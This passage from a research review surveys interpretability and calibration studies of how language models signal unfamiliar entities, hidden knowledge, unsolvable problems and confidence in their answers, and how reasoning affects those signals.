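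One feature in the 2-billion-parameter model was active on names such as Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and another, the "unknown" feature, was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both features worked across all four subjects. The "unknown" feature was also more active on the titles of songs released after the model's training data ended.

The researchers then changed the features in the chat version of the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction, d, to the activations:

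h_new = h + αd

Researchers asked a model 100 questions about unknown items, some of which it normally refused to answer. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused nearly all of them. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

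The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. To strengthen a feature, the researchers added a vector about twice as large as the activations, so this part of the experiment shows what the feature can do but not how much it matters in normal use. Removing the direction is better evidence that the model ordinarily relies on it. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, before its developers trained it to refuse, so refusal training seems to have used an existing signal.

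Some later parts of the network normally use a name to find facts about the person or thing it refers to. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made these parts use the name less, even when the model had stored such facts. A false signal of unfamiliarity could therefore stop a model from recalling facts it has stored.

A model may recognise a person's name without having stored a particular fact about them, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, and a familiarity signal could then encourage it to guess. In a separate test, the researchers looked for features that predicted a small Gemma chat model's errors on questions it had not refused. One feature, measured before the answer began, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

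These experiments don't separate missing facts from failed recall, because the researchers judged what a model knew from its answers.

### Right answers that a model doesn't produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for the facts themselves. (Gekhman later led the study of how reasoning helps recall.) They gave a model's possible answers to a question different kinds of score and measured how well each kind ranked them:

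K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

For example, when asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two acceptable answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one acceptable and one wrong answer. Ranking the candidates by the model's probability of generating them put the acceptable answer first in three pairs. Ranking them by the model's response when asked whether each was true did so in five, and ranking them by a linear probe's score did so in all eight. But the probe's highest score was only 0.47, so it rated even the best candidate as more likely wrong than right.

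The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe ranked answers better than every method based on the model's output probabilities, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

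Such a probe can't help much if the right answer isn't among the candidates. Using it to choose from the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

Gekhman and colleagues argue that ranking answers to the same question is better evidence of knowledge than judging single statements, because a model may register that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. But they trained their probe on about 2,000 other questions with labelled answers, so it may have learned general clues, such as that a manufacturer often shares a name with its product, which would help with the Volvo question. Repeating the test on facts from after the model's training would show how much these clues contribute.

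The results otherwise fit the behavioural tests in which models complete a passage correctly but can't answer questions about it.

### Probing the reasoning about unsolvable problems

Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models often notice missing information and answer anyway. They also trained probes on activations from the reasoning, using 2,000 pairs of mathematics problems, one solvable and one unsolvable in each pair, and sampling 1,000 tokens from the reasoning about each problem. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the reasoning so far.

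The probes became more accurate as the reasoning continued, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise internally that a problem is unsolvable, even when they go on to answer it.

A simpler possible explanation for the rise in accuracy is that the probe detects doubts the model has already written down. By the end of its reasoning, the model may have written that the problem lacks information, and the activations reflect the text so far. Training a classifier on the text alone would show whether the activations add any information beyond it.

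The researchers checked the probe after each segment of reasoning to decide when to intervene. If it indicated that the problem was probably unsolvable, they inserted an instruction not to make assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if information was missing. They also made the model stop reasoning early. The table shows the results on competition problems.

| Model | Unsolvable problems declined | Solvable problems answered correctly |
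|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning early without the instruction raised its share of invented answers from 16.6% to 30.3%, while the full method, which includes the instruction, lowered it to 12.4%.

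They also tried interrupting the model and intervening if it answered "I don't know". With this trigger, R1 Distill Qwen 7B declined only 41.6% of the unsolvable problems, and Qwen3-8B declined 67.3%. The probe evidently detected cases that the interim answers missed, though it had the advantage of being trained on similar problems.

When interrupted, the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability in cases that later failed than in cases that ended in abstention. In the failed cases, the models may therefore have registered the problem too weakly to abstain.

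### What reasoning does to token probabilities

Reasoning can make errors harder to detect from a model's output probabilities. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers with and without step-by-step prompting, using AUROC to measure how well the option probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

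| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school science | 90.5% → 97.7% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic subjects | 80.8% → 91.6% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B, school science | 67.4% → 87.9% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B, academic subjects | 54.6% → 77.4% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

Without reasoning, the models tended to give wrong answers lower probabilities than right ones. With reasoning, R1 Distill gave many wrong answers probabilities as high as those of right ones. This is unsurprising, because once the reasoning has concluded that the answer is B, "B" is a very likely next token whether or not it is right.

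The drop in AUROC doesn't prove that reasoning hides errors, though. Reasoning also corrected many answers, perhaps mainly ones the model was unsure about. The remaining errors would then be harder to detect even if their probabilities had not changed. Comparing only questions that a model gets wrong in both modes would help separate these effects.

In a larger test, Cheng and colleagues applied eight detection methods to answers from four models. Step-by-step prompting lowered the methods' AUROC in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. If prompting made no difference, we would expect declines in about half, so the overall effect is modest.

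The effect varied between methods. A method based on the probability of the answer's tokens got worse in 64 of 96 comparisons, and one that asks a model to check an answer against other samples got worse in 68. Two scores computed from hidden activations and attention got worse in 53 and 41. These two results give little support to the researchers' description of methods based on internal states as especially vulnerable.

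Reasoning can mislead a model that rates its own answer. In one example, a model asked for Walter Matthau's first film gave a wrong answer and cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling occasionally produced the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, which at least showed that the first answer was unstable.

Cheng and colleagues left out methods that need special training, including trained probes, so their results don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues. Reasoning may weaken the signal in the output probabilities but still leave a signal in the activations that a trained probe can find.

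### Probes that check each step

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate whether each step of a model's reasoning is correct. The probe is a small neural network, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and its input is the model's activations throughout the step. They trained it on about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems, in which a language model had labelled each step as right or wrong.

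The next table shows scores for finding wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The scores are average PR-AUC, the same measure used for the rewording method, and are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Mathematics | Planning and general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Token probability, no training | 0.174 | 0.418 |
| Best large checking model, with 7 billion parameters | 0.514 | 0.595 |
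| Probe, with steps labelled by Qwen3-8B itself | 0.498 | 0.667 |

The untrained method did only slightly better than chance, consistent with the weak detectors in Cheng and colleagues' tests. The probe did much better, even on subjects outside its training. Its advantage over the large checking models was less consistent when the models being tested reasoned in their own style instead of in separate numbered steps. In that setting, the probe scored slightly higher than the best checking model on Qwen3-1.7B (0.447 against 0.427) but lower on Qwen3-32B (0.585 against 0.613).

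Finding errors is easier than correcting them. When Ni and colleagues used the probes to choose among several complete solutions, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 59.8% to between 61.9% and 62.8%. Choosing a correct solution whenever there was one would have raised it to 72.1%. The test questions mostly required reasoning with general knowledge, so the results don't show whether a probe can detect invented details about obscure facts.

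### The confidence a model states

Most users can't see a model's activations, but they can ask how confident it is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by stated confidence:

calibration error = Σ (n_g/N) × |share right in group g − average confidence in group g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in the group and N is the total. Calibration and AUROC measure different things. A model that is right on 80% of questions and always reports 80% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

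Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure, including AUROC, in 33 of 36 comparisons. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off should have been the clearest test, but its reasoning-on figures match those of another model, QwQ, in every column, so one set is probably a copying error.

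A better test used three ordinary models and added examples to the prompt that showed how to explore alternatives and reconsider. On TriviaQA, the examples cut GLM-4's calibration error from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than 2 points. The other two models also improved on both measures. Because the models' parameters did not change, the improvement must come from the prompt and the reasoning it produced.

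The researchers then edited R1 Distill Qwen 32B's reasoning and asked for its answer and confidence again.

| Reasoning on TriviaQA | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives improved the model's calibration and helped it separate right answers from wrong ones. Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident but also improved this separation, because it stated 95% confidence in most right answers and 65% in most wrong ones.

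Other studies have found that more reasoning makes models overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from low to high. Accuracy rose and calibration error fell on difficult science questions, but on SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose much more.

On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, calibration error equals the average stated confidence, because accuracy is zero. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, so both became more confident while still answering incorrectly. Having a new copy of the model look for flaws in the reasoning reduced overconfidence in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but increased it in Claude.

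Differences in the comparisons and the questions help reconcile these findings. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared extended reasoning with little or none, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. When Yoon and colleagues made models reason for longer by adding "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve either. The questions also differed in difficulty. The 32B models answered about 70% to 80% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but models do much worse on SimpleQA. On those harder questions, extra reasoning can add support for a wrong answer without adding knowledge.

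*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident about climate statements, although reasoning models still ranked highest. It compares a model's confidence in each statement with experts' confidence, which is a different task from judging the model's own answer. *KalshiBench* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting was worse calibrated than simpler models on prediction-market questions, but those models differ in more than reasoning.

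Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, also argue that long reasoning can cause overconfidence. Their evidence is weak because they used 47 trick questions, and the only model they tested at several reasoning budgets had its lowest calibration error at the largest budget.

Difficulty can affect calibration without any change in reasoning. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death and say how likely the guess was to fall within a given range. With the narrowest range, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. Models sold as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. The researchers prompted all the models to reason step by step, so the gap reflects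 differences between models, not the effect of turning reasoning on.

The timing of a model's confidence estimate also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether a particular answer is right. A model could reasonably be 60% confident before reasoning and 95% or 10% confident afterwards. Developers who want a model to decline before it starts guessing need the earlier estimate.

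Training may help a model express uncertainty that it already represents internally. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training mainly changed how the last layers turned internal signals into stated confidence. The training reduced overconfident errors without making the reasoning less accurate.

### Telling the explanations apart

A sign that an answer will be wrong doesn't distinguish between a fact the model lacks and one it failed to recall. In either case, the model may also fail to abstain when it should. The table shows what internal evidence would support each explanation.

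| Explanation | Evidence in the activations | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | Probes rank the right answer no better than they do for facts from after training | Supplying the fact |
| The model fails to recall it | Probes rank the right answer above plausible wrong ones | A hint, another wording or some reasoning |
| The model fails to abstain | A warning sign appears before the answer, but the model answers anyway | Strengthening the sign, if the model then declines these questions and few others |

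To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to make all three measurements on the same questions at several levels of reasoning effort. They would also need to train a new probe at each level, because reasoning changes the activations. A probe trained on direct answers might fail on reasoned ones even if the activations still contained the information.

Finding no signal would be weaker evidence than finding one, because a simple probe can miss information that the activations hold in a more complex form. Ni and colleagues detected fewer of the errors when they replaced their small network with a linear probe that judged one token at a time.
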